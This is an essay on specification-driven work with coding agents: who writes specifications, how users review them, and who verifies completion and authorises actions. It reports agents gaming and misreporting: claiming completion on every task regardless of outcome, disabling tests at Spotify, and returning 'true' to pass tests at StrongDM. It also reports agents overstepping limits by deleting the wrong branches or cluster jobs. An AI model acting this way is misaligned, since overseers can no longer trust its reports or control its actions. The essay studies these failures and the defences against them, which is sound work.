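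On simpler tasks, two strong models had a pass rate of 59% when they wrote code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about edge cases first. The benefit on these tasks seems to come from thinking before coding, which the agent can do without giving the user a document to approve.

### What 18 pairs of students did

Pinto and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens to specifications when agents can write them. In their study, 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines. They had to write a dated specification before each part of the code and label every commit (a saved set of changes) with the agent that produced it and the specification it implemented. Afterwards, 33 of the 36 students answered a survey.

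Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, while students declared only 3 (1%) as handwritten. The other 30% had no declared origin, and agents wrote at least some of those too. The agent-committed specifications were more complete than the undeclared ones, with a median of 677 words compared with 197, and 91% contained acceptance criteria compared with 73%.

These labels record only who saved the file, so they don't show who thought of its contents. Pinto and colleagues found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification. The shortest was "you can write the spec", which leaves nearly every decision to the agent unless the students had already discussed the project with it. But the median was 120 words, and some prompts dictated the sections in detail, so some students may have influenced the contents more than the 69% suggests. The assignment didn't require students to write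 the specifications themselves.

Students or agents revised only 12% of the specifications after coding began, and only one specification explicitly replaced an earlier one. Another 14% arrived in the same commit as the code they described, so they could hardly have guided it. Anthropic's course suggests counting the changes to intent.md after design work begins. A low count, like the one in the student projects, is hard to interpret because it can mean that the draft was right or that nobody went back to it.

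Only 39% of the added lines of code came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. This figure is a poor measure of whether the specifications governed the code. In five projects that labelled their commits consistently, more than 90% of lines traced to a specification. One of them, DeliveryFast, reached 100%, but 99.5% of its code was a script and the filler it generated, which the application never used. In the Trim project, only 2% of lines traced to a specification, and almost all of the code was also filler.

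In the survey, 33% of students agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and 27% said the same of the code. More students (48%) agreed that the specification described the system they wanted, so some thought the agent had described their system correctly but did not feel that the description was theirs. One student claimed credit for 70% of the ideas in a project and none of the code, which the student had not read. An agent had committed all of that project's specifications.

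Of the 33 students, 17 (52%) felt responsible for the application's defects, but six of those 17 could not have changed the code without the agent. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it.

Pinto and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much of a team's specifications agents wrote and how much ownership students felt over the specification and application (correlation −0.13). This is weak evidence that authorship doesn't matter, because agent authorship varied little. Most teams delegated heavily, and both members of a pair had the same value. With 33 answers, a correlation also had to reach about 0.35 to be significant.

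Students who read more of the agent's code reported more ownership of the specification and application (0.36) and more knowledge of the code (0.35). Reading may have caused this, or students who already felt involved may have read more. Doing more of the prompting was not enough to understand the code. In 14 pairs where one partner made clearly more commits, that partner usually felt more ownership of the code but didn't report knowing it significantly better.

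One team backdated its specifications. On the day of the deadline, a student on the UmbraTrail project asked the agent for specifications dated from the start of the repository, adding that "it cannot be from today". The team then replaced the project's commit history, which had 39 commits and no specifications, with one that had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Three of those 22 were dated before the repository existed. Only 4% of the team's specifications had an agent's label, so the 69% figure probably understates how many specifications agents wrote.

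Pinto and colleagues detected the forgery because GitHub keeps a separate activity log. Anthropic's course relies on Git's author, timestamp and revision history as evidence of who specified what. UmbraTrail shows that anyone who can rewrite the history can fake that evidence, so a team that needs to prove an approval should keep a record outside the repository.

The study covers one elective course, and the size target encouraged some of the worst behaviour. Only three projects reached 100,000 lines, and all three used filler to get there. Professionals who have to maintain their software have more reason to read the specification and more practice at it than the students, 39% of whom had never written a specification before asking an agent for code. The students' survey answers also went to their own instructor, which may have made them overstate their involvement.

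### What plan rejections reveal about attention

Figures from ordinary users look more encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinize plans more and often approve individual commands by reflex.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a rejection rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the user's attention. Let b be the share of proposals that the user would object to on a careful reading, d the chance that the user notices and rejects such a proposal, and f the chance that the user rejects an acceptable one. Then:

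rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Suppose users never reject an acceptable plan. They would reject 39% of plans if 39% were bad and they caught them all, or if 78% were bad and they caught half. Similarly, a 3% rejection rate for permission prompts would be ideal if only 3% of the commands were objectionable. Most commands are routine, so users would reject plans more often even if they reviewed both with equal care.

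Measuring d requires planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Anthropic did this with permission prompts, and paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it reports no such test for plans. The 39% shows that users don't approve plans automatically. It also suggests that Claude's first proposal is often not what the user wants, although some rejections may just be requests for another option.

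Plans are also easier for users to review than specifications. A user can read a short plan in a minute or two, but not INNOQ's 1,070 lines. Rejecting an approach they dislike is easier than noticing a missing requirement, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, planning first did little to fill such gaps.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures more directly how users and Claude divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

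Most users of Claude Code still decide most of what they want built, but Anthropic's study can't show how much of that is approval of Claude's proposals. The model credits each decision to one party, so if Claude proposes an approach and the user accepts it, the result leaves out one party's contribution. An assumption that neither mentioned may be missing from the list of decisions. Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use, where Claude presumably decides more.

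The same study offers some evidence that the approver's expertise matters. A model rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests, committed work or the user's confirmation. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but the ratings and outcomes come from the same transcripts, so a user whose session goes badly may look less expert.

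A programming background made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Someone like Ortiz, who knows how insurance claims work, may therefore judge a draft about claims better than a programmer without that knowledge.

### When approval counts as authorship

An approved specification expresses the user's intent if it contains decisions the user made, not just ones the user failed to object to. To make those decisions, the user must know the subject well enough to judge the draft and must actually read it. The draft must also distinguish what the user said from what the agent added. Otherwise the user has to search the whole text for assumptions, because a choice the agent made, such as "Email already registered", looks the same as a requirement from the prompt.

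The user must also be able to change the draft before much work depends on it, and must approve later changes. Kiro's standard workflow has approval steps that let the user make early changes. With Quick Spec, the user can do this only by going back to the documents before starting the tasks. Neither can make the user read the draft, and the students' experience suggests that many won't under a deadline.

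The specification also has to govern the work once the user has approved it. InfoQ's article reports a small experiment in which five reviewers each checked two AI-generated banking services, one with an approved specification and one without. They found about the same share of the defects either way (52.5% and 51.8%). With the specification, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement, whereas without it they had no requirements to cite. The reviews took 48 minutes with the specification and 27 without. An approved specification therefore gives reviewers a standard to apply, but if the user approved a wrong assumption without noticing it, the reviewers will hold the code to that assumption.

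Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for courses that want to teach specification, requiring students to commit a first draft before any agent edits it. The teacher can then assess the difference between that draft and the final version. If the agent writes the first draft instead, students could record what they changed and why.

The same rule could help other users. A person's first draft records what they wanted before they saw the agent's version, and it makes the agent's additions easy to identify. Drafting first may also help people keep a sense of ownership. Pinto and colleagues cite research on AI-assisted writing in which ownership fell most when the AI drafted the text.

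Even trained people leave requirements out, as Onagh and Nayebi found, but the user's first draft can be a few lines on the goal, the reasons and the limits, which the agent can expand. Incompleteness therefore isn't a strong objection to this rule. A more serious one is that some users learn what they want only by reacting to a proposal. A first draft can also be as ambiguous as "remove duplicates", so the agent may still have to ask what the user means.

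So far the case for a human first draft rests mainly on these arguments, because nobody in the student study had to write one. Pinto and colleagues plan to require student drafts next time the course runs. They also plan to replace the 100,000-line target with one based on scope and to enforce the rules automatically. If the results improve, it will be hard to tell how much the drafts contributed.

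## Who should check the specification, and who should check the work against it?

A specification can miss the user's meaning, and work can fail to meet the specification. These two causes of the intent gap need separate checks by different parties. The user should check the specification, since Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. Checking the work against the specification doesn't require knowing what the user had in mind, so a test runner, a proof checker or a second person can do it instead of the agent that did the work.

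The user's attention is the scarcer resource, so it helps to ask for input that takes little effort to give and reveals a lot.

### Checking a specification with examples

With TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri and colleagues first described in 2022, the user judges examples instead of code. A language model writes several candidate programs and possible tests from the user's request. TiCoder looks for inputs for which the candidates produce different outputs and shows the user a test that uses one of these inputs. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

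Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, three delete every repeated number, and one has a bug and returns the list unchanged. All ten return [1,2,3] for the list [1,2,3], so a test on that list can't distinguish them. On [1,2,3,2,4] they give three different answers. If the user rejects [1,2,3,4], that rules out six programs. If the user then accepts [1,3,4], that rules out the faulty program too and leaves the three that do what the user meant. The accepted test stays in the project to catch later changes that break this behavior.

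Lahiri reports a 2024 study of TiCoder in which 15 professional developers evaluated AI-generated code for benchmark problems. They were correct 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it, and their cognitive load fell. The study was small, the tool's own developers ran it, and the models of the time made far more mistakes than current ones. The study shows that judging examples can work much better than reading code, but the gain can't be assumed to be as large with current models.

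The method can't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share, and Richter and Papadakis found that shared misreadings are common. Lahiri adds that sampling many programs takes a lot of compute once the task is larger than a function or two.

Later work has mostly developed the idea instead of repeating the study. ClarifyGPT and CONTRA turn disagreements between programs into questions. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) replaces single examples with multiple-choice questions about general behaviour. If a table has several rows for the same user, for instance, the options are one output row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Each option corresponds to a different postcondition, so one answer applies to every table. However, the user has to understand a general statement, and the list has to include the option they want.

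People are not very good at judging general statements written as code. Kaufman, Murali and their co-authors showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition written by a model (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 2026). The programmers judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. With poor explanations, programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none.

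These figures imply that a programmer's approval is weak evidence. If every misjudged postcondition counts as a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, the programmers approved 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of a model's postconditions are correct to begin with. Among those that a programmer approves, the share is:

(0.8 × 0.74) / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.51) ≈ 0.85

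Review has raised the user's justified confidence from 80% to 85%, a small gain for the effort. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, but that matters less than usual because the experiment tests the readers rather than the models. A better model would write fewer faulty postconditions, but those might be harder to spot.

The two experiments are compatible because they set different tasks. TiCoder's users judged one output for one input, while Kaufman and Murali's programmers had to work out what a formula implied for every input. The programmers also judged the formula against a function and its documentation rather than their own intent. Tools should probably show users concrete results and leave formulas to machines, although neither study compares both approaches on the same people. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, notes a related gap and suggests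 comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, to measure how many errors each catches for a given number of interruptions.

### Sound and complete specifications

Examples can also measure the quality of a specification before any code exists. Lahiri uses two measures. A specification is sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Let T be a set of tests, each pairing an input i with a correct output o. A specification S is sound with respect to T if it accepts every pair (i, o). To measure completeness, a program changes each correct output into a wrong one, o′, and counts how often S notices:

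completeness = (wrong outputs that S rejects) / (wrong outputs tried)

GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements two lists have in common. It forbids repeats and requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require the result to include every shared number. The corrected version adds that requirement. For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3].

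| Output | Correct? | One-way specification | Two-way specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,3] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this test. The one-way version rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, and the two-way version scores 100%.

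A score of 100% means only that the specification rejected every wrong output somebody thought to try. Both versions accept [3,2]. If the user wants the result in ascending order, [3,2] is a fifth wrong output, and the two-way version's score falls to 80%. Soundness also depends on what the user wants. If the user wants repeats kept, the correct output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] is [2,2], which both versions would reject. A program can calculate the scores, but someone who knows the intent has to supply the correct outputs and say which changes make them wrong.

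Automatic scoring still catches errors that experts overlook. Lahiri reports that scoring the set of specifications that included this one found five with errors that human reviewers had missed. Three had the wrong quality label, and copying errors had made the other two inconsistent.

### Agents that judge their own specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym* (May 2026), Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues tested whether agents can write faithful formal specifications from a clear description. They asked agents to specify 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, in Verus, a system for proving that Rust programs are correct. For each problem, the agent had to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. It could run its draft on three sample tests, all showing valid cases.

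The hidden tests included "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. The hacks supplied the invalid inputs and wrong outputs that a good specification should reject. Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri, so the table avoids both words.

| Model | Accepted every valid case | Also rejected every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
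| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. A specification that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it lets a verifier certify a faulty program without warning, whereas somebody investigates when correct code fails.

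Newer models have replaced most of these, and many of the open models' failures came from code that did not compile. Each agent was also limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. A more lasting result is that an agent that can do a task can't necessarily define success at it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in ordinary Python, 153 (82%) of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

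The same model also reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, and it passed 49 of them (26%). An agent's review is therefore useful as a first filter, since it caught the rest, but a user who relied on it alone would accept many bad specifications. Running the specifications against examples caught all 191, but only because people had already written those examples.

A second agent may do better if it is told to attack the specification. In *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), Eisele advises users to have one agent draft the smallest specification that another could safely implement, with its assumptions and open questions marked. A different agent then attacks the draft, looking for contradictions, untestable claims, missing failure modes, and ways to pass the written criteria while violating the intent. In the duplicates example, this agent could point out that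 [1,1,3,4] satisfies the postcondition.

Eisele offers no measurements. The attacking agent has no more information about the user than the first agent had, so it can find where decisions are missing, but the user still has to make them. This is a good use of a second agent because users read a list of five open questions more carefully than a page of finished prose.

### Completion claims

Checking the work against the specification is a different job from checking the specification itself, and the usual arrangement for it is weak. In most systems, the agent that reads the specification also does the work, judges the result and reports that it has finished. Li, Ma and colleagues measured the consequences in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), using the 87 SkillsBench tasks. A model first extracted 509 directions from the prompts, files and skills that the agents could see. Seven models then attempted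 the tasks and satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions.

The agents claimed to have completed far more tasks than they had. Their claimed completion rate exceeded the official pass rate by 28.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the smallest gap, and by 37.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest. Each task had nearly six directions on average, and missing one could be enough to fail the whole task.

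For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate and the gap add up to exactly 100%, which means that these agents claimed completion on every task. The gap is therefore the same as their failure rate, and it doesn't show that Gemini exaggerates more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Their claims carried no information because the agents made them whether or not the work was done.

The set-up contributed to this, because an ordinary run ended when the agent declared itself finished, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents would have admitted doubts if asked. But many coding agents also stop when they judge that they are finished, so their users learn little from being told that the work is done.

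### How SpecHarness decides that work is finished

Li and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent propose that a task is complete, but to require outside evidence to establish it. In their system, SpecHarness, a model reads everything the agent will see before the agent starts and turns it into a list of requirements, each linked to the sentence it came from. A requirement becomes mandatory only if a fixed program can check it reliably. Before running the agents, Li and colleagues tested each checking program on cases that met the requirement, deliberate violations, missing inputs and breakdowns, and 250 of the 278 candidates qualified.

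The agent then plans and works as usual. When it changes something, the checking programs inspect the actual files and ignore the agent's account of them. SpecHarness records the results in a ledger that the agent cannot edit. If a check fails, SpecHarness sends the agent the failure and the sentence behind it, and the agent can attempt a repair. It may finish only under this condition:

finishing allowed ⇒ every mandatory requirement has a pass that is still current

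One task asks for a web page that displays data using a local copy of D3, a graphics library. The task passes only if the checking program confirms that the required files exist and that the page loads the local copy, regardless of what the agent reports. If the agent edits the page afterwards, the earlier pass no longer counts, and the program must check the new version.

| Average over seven models | Agent decides when it has finished | SpecHarness |
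|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| Runs accepted as complete that had failed | 32.8% | 12.8% |
| Directions not satisfied | 17.4% | 9.3% |

All seven models improved with SpecHarness, which used about 1.5 times as many tokens and took about a quarter longer, not counting the work of preparing the checks. It also raised the average score from 86.2% to 91.3% on 1,042 decisions governed by written guidelines, such as whether to cancel a booking.

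The most useful figure for a user is the share of accepted work that is right, which follows from the first two rows of the table. When the agent decides, it is at most 61.1 / (61.1 + 32.8), or 65%. With SpecHarness it is at most 73.1 / (73.1 + 12.8), or 85%. That is a large improvement, but roughly one accepted task in seven still fails.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the rule about who signs off. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the SpecHarness agents received detailed feedback and a chance to repair their work, and the ordinary agents did not. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the rest of the system but without the rule, and report that it passed 81.6% of tasks and that 25.3% of runs failed but were accepted as complete. The two figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100% and no run can be in both groups. If the pass rate is correct, feedback and repair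 account for about three-quarters of the improvement in that model's pass rate, and the rule mainly keeps failed work from being accepted.

SpecHarness doesn't enforce subjective requirements, because no fixed program can decide whether a report is clear or a page looks professional. The agent sees these requirements as advice and can finish without meeting them. Requirements the checks couldn't cover caused 35 of the 164 remaining failures. That count understates the problem, because SkillsBench uses automatic tests to decide which tasks pass, and those tests can't measure clarity or taste either.

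A message that all checks have passed could therefore mislead a user more than no message would. The completion report should list the requirements that nothing has checked, so the user can focus their review on those.

The list of requirements is also a model's reading of the specification. On a set of practice tasks, the chosen model found 77 of the 81 requirements that human annotators had identified. If the model misses a requirement, the work isn't checked for it, and if it misreads one, the work is held strictly to the wrong requirement. Because the list is in effect a new specification, the user should see it before the work starts.

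At Spotify, background coding agents can't open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, if the formatting, build or test checks fail. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), the company then added a separate model that compares the change with the original prompt, because some agents went beyond their instructions and disabled unreliable tests. Using the original prompt is a good choice because a judge that worked from the agent's own summary of the task would inherit any misreading in it.

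### When one agent writes everything

An agent that reads "remove duplicates" in the usual way may write a specification that calls for one copy of each number, a program that keeps one copy, and a test that expects [1,2,3,4]. Every check then passes, but this shows only that the agent was consistent. If the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, leaving [1,3,4], the program is wrong even though the passing checks suggest it is right.

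The developer Paul Stack reports something like this from Swamp, a project in which agents write all the code. Swamp had more than 12,000 passing unit tests, but bugs still appeared at release. According to *Who Owns the Test Oracle?* (2026), a post by Claude on a software consultant's blog, Stack's explanation is that the agent writes each function and its test from the same understanding. This is a secondhand account of one project, and tests of small units also miss some bugs for other reasons, such as faults in how the units fit together.

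Agents also sometimes cheat when writing or satisfying tests, even if they understand the specification. StrongDM, the company with the 34,900-word specification, found that its agents passed narrow tests by making the code return "true", so it moved from tests towards scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison concludes from StrongDM's experience that agent-written tests help only if the agents don't cheat.

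Independence helps with both problems. Suppose a request has two possible readings and any reader picks the right one with probability 0.8. If one agent writes both the program and the tests, it is wrong 20% of the time and the tests don't catch the error. If one agent writes the program and another independently writes the tests, both pick the wrong reading only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They disagree 32% of the time, in which case the tests fail and the user is asked which reading is right.

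Two copies of one model fall somewhere between 4% and 20%, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, came closer to independence when they handled the results of a security audit. For most issues, one of them produced the tests that exposed the fault and the other fixed it. This put two people on each issue, with coding agents running different models (Willison, 2026).

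*Teaching the Agent Our Craft*, by the consultancy 8th Light, describes a tool in which one agent writes tests without seeing the program, and a script stops that agent from changing anything except test files. This prevents the tests from simply describing whatever the program happens to do. But if another agent wrote the specification and misread the user, tests based on it will repeat the mistake. Separating the tests from the code therefore improves the check on the work but not the check on the specification.

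So the user should contribute something to the tests that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. In the duplicates case, one example is enough, but a general rule can cover more cases. In *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani recommends stating what must never happen and then using thousands of generated inputs to try to make it happen. A user could say that no number which occurs twice in the input may appear in the output, and let the agent write the code that tries to break the rule. Osmani expects people to remain responsible for what they release, but to review evidence of this kind along with the code.

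### Outdated specifications and tests

A specification that was right when the user approved it can become wrong later. In *Spec-Driven Development: Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement* (October 2026), Eisele describes a project that used IBM's coding tool Bob, in which the shopping cart policy in the design changed from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked by its number to a test. But the assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result, had not been updated to match the new policy.

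The links recorded that a test existed for the requirement, but nobody had checked that it tested the requirement's current version. Suppose a shop changes its policy on how long it keeps unpaid carts. The old tests could still pass because the program still deletes carts after 30 days, as the old policy required. They could also pass after the program has changed if they check only a ten-day-old cart, which survives under either policy.

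TiCoder finds an input on which two programs differ, and its method works equally well for two versions of a specification. Whenever a requirement changes, the agent can look for a case in which the old and new versions disagree, confirm the right outcome with the user, and add it as a test. A 60-day-old cart is such a case, because the old policy deletes it and the new one keeps it. If the existing tests already contain a case like this, at least one of them should fail until somebody updates it. A change in requirements that breaks no tests is therefore a warning sign.

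SpecHarness addresses a related problem by tying each pass to the versions of the files, settings and checks it depended on. Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes after checks had passed. SpecHarness withdrew all 595 affected results, and 95.8% of them passed again when rechecked. Without this feature, all 248 changes left an outdated pass that an agent could have used to finish. Automatic rechecking would not be enough in Eisele's case, because a test that still checks for 30 days will pass again on a program that still uses 30 days. The test itself has to change.

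Prose instructions are harder to keep current because nothing fails when they go out of date. According to *Harness engineering*, OpenAI tried putting all its guidance for coding agents into one large AGENTS.md file and found that it "rots instantly". People stopped maintaining the file, and agents couldn't tell which rules still held. The company advises giving agents a short map instead of a manual. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) argues that some of the user's decisions need to become checks that can reject a change after the original conversation is gone.

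### Who may change a specification during a task

Users have to be able to change a specification midway, because they discover some preferences only when they see a result. Agents may also find good reasons to change it, such as two requirements that conflict or a system that can't do what the specification assumes. But an agent can also make a failing check pass by changing the check, as the agents at Spotify did when they disabled tests.

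The rule about completion extends to this case. The agent can propose a change to the specification, and the requirement's owner decides whether to adopt it. A useful proposal would include an example whose correct result would change, since people judge examples better than general statements. Until the owner answers, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the disputed point.

Adding checks needs less control than removing them. An agent that writes extra tests may waste some time, but it leaves the approved checks in place. Deleting an approved check, loosening it or marking it as optional should always require the owner's consent. Software can enforce this by denying the agent write access to the approved tests, much as 8th Light's script confines its test-writer to test files. The record of approvals also has to be kept where the agent can't rewrite it, given how easily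 one student team backdated its specifications.

In a one-person project, the user is the owner and can approve the specification with a one-word reply. In an organisation, the user may not have the authority to change the requirement. For example, a developer who asks an agent to fix the cart tests shouldn't be able to set the retention period as a side effect if someone else is responsible for that policy.

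Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, propose shared infrastructure for this. They argue that each team deploying agents now invents its own policy format, monitoring and records, and that these are incompatible. In the systems they surveyed, specifications were typically system prompts that individual engineers edited as they saw fit, without the review and version control that a database design would get.

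Their proposal has six principles. The people who know the subject should be able to write the specification, and specifications by different teams should combine without contradiction. A term such as "customer" should mean the same thing in every system. The constraints should hold even if the agent or an outsider tries to break them. Each decision to allow or block an action should be traceable to a specific clause and version. Every specification should have an owner and a set process for changing it.

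The last two principles matter most for changes during a task. One of Kumar and Jha's sample specifications, for an agent that advises doctors on doses, names a clinical safety committee as its authority and requires the medical director and the head of information security to approve a new version. If the agent blocks a recommendation, a reviewer can see which rule applied at the time and who approved it. Without version numbers, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent broke the rule or the rule changed afterwards.

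The same structure would have helped with the cart policy if each test had also recorded the version it was written for. When the owner approved version two, every test for version one would have needed to be reviewed again.

Kumar and Jha's diagnosis rests on an informal survey, and they concede that existing policy languages such as Cedar already provide versioning and review for access rules. They are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into warehouses, but have published no measurements from it. Data warehouses are a favourable place to start because engineers have spent decades writing down rules for them, such as that each customer must have exactly one current record. Sign-off by two directors would be excessive for a script that removes duplicates from a list, so most users need only a small part of the proposal: a version number, a named owner, and tests that the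 agent can't weaken without asking.

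## Does asking for a result authorise the steps the agent takes?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes two cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the project's shared server, selects those that match a pattern, and tries to delete them. In the other, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through the jobs running on a shared computing cluster and tries to delete the one with the closest name.

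Both requests state a goal, but neither settles what the agent may do to reach it. The first user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and nobody could undo the deletion. The second user consented to a cancellation, but the job the agent picked could belong to someone else.

Authorisation is the user's consent to a particular action, which is separate from whether the action serves the user's goal. Deleting every old branch on a server might suit a user who never agreed to it. A user can also order the deletion of a named branch that the project turns out to need. A specification can therefore describe the finished work perfectly and still leave unclear which actions the agent may take.

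### Implied authority

Under Anthropic's rule for Claude Code, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise starting work.

Applying this rule to every step would make delegation pointless, because an agent that fixes a bug has to choose which files to read, which commands to run and what to edit. By contrast, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the general US rule for human agents, which is that an agent has authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal (the person they act for) has said or done, that the principal wants the action. A teaching text on Open Casebook quotes another section, which covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives.

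The casebook's example is a request to repair the brakes. The request covers turning a socket wrench without separate permission, but it plainly doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. Ordering parts is less clear, though the request probably covers it if the repair needs them. A Lumen Learning textbook explains that without implied authority, describing an agent's duties would take so much effort that using one would be inefficient.

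Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply this to AI agents and compare an agent's authority to a specification. Suppose someone tells an agent to send a document overnight, for up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. If the agent has reason to doubt that the Postal Service, which charges $75, will deliver on time, it may pay $95 for UPS. It may not pay $150, because it has discretion only within the stated limits.

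The two approaches would probably give the same result in Anthropic's cases. An agent could do a sensible cleanup without changing anything on the server, so deleting the remote branches was not necessary. Picking a job because its name looks similar is a guess, and is not a reasonable belief unless something else points to the same job. A human assistant who did either would have a weak claim to have been authorised.

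Anthropic's rule also covers fewer steps than it seems to. Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. It also permits some other routine steps, such as installing software packages the project already lists. In effect, the agent has implied authority for these steps, and the conservative rule governs steps that could do real damage. This division fits the rule for when to ask, under which a small doubt matters most when a mistake would be serious.

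There are still reasons to be stricter with software than with people. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who overspends may have to pay the extra $50, but the law can't discipline software this way, whoever ends up paying for the damage. An AI agent may also hold more power than its task needs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people entrusted with a power may be authorised to use it for only some of the purposes it makes possible. Similarly, an agent whose login lets it delete branches on the server isn't necessarily authorised to delete them.

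### How often agents guess

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when a harmless request leaves something unclear. They built 69 tasks in maintaining and running software, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For each task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all, and kept the environment and the correct action the same.

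The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action and how precisely they identified its target, with four levels of each. They also differed in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. The agents ran in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run. A run counted as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

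| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Overstepped | Ended by asking the user | Overstepped, as a share of runs where the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
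| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

The agent crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract reports a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

An unclear target had the largest effect on whether the agent did only what was intended. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did so in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. Making the intended action unclear lowered the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

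Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This is a serious problem for implied authority, because a delegate who may fill gaps without asking should be more careful when more is at stake.

Ji and colleagues deliberately made their instructions ambiguous, so agents should overstep less often in ordinary work. They also used small or older models, and newer ones are improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

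### Whether a way to ask prevents overstepping

Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8% of its runs with a question in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from an explicit tool for asking the user, and they advise people to choose a harness that has one. They didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

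The extra questions in Codex also didn't reduce mistakes. The model overstepped in 32.6% of runs there and 32.2% in OpenCode. Fewer runs in Codex ended with exactly the intended work, and fewer ended with only a plan or trial run. The questions therefore seem to have replaced those outcomes rather than the guesses. That makes sense if an agent guesses mainly when it doesn't realise it is guessing, since it then has no reason to use a tool for asking.

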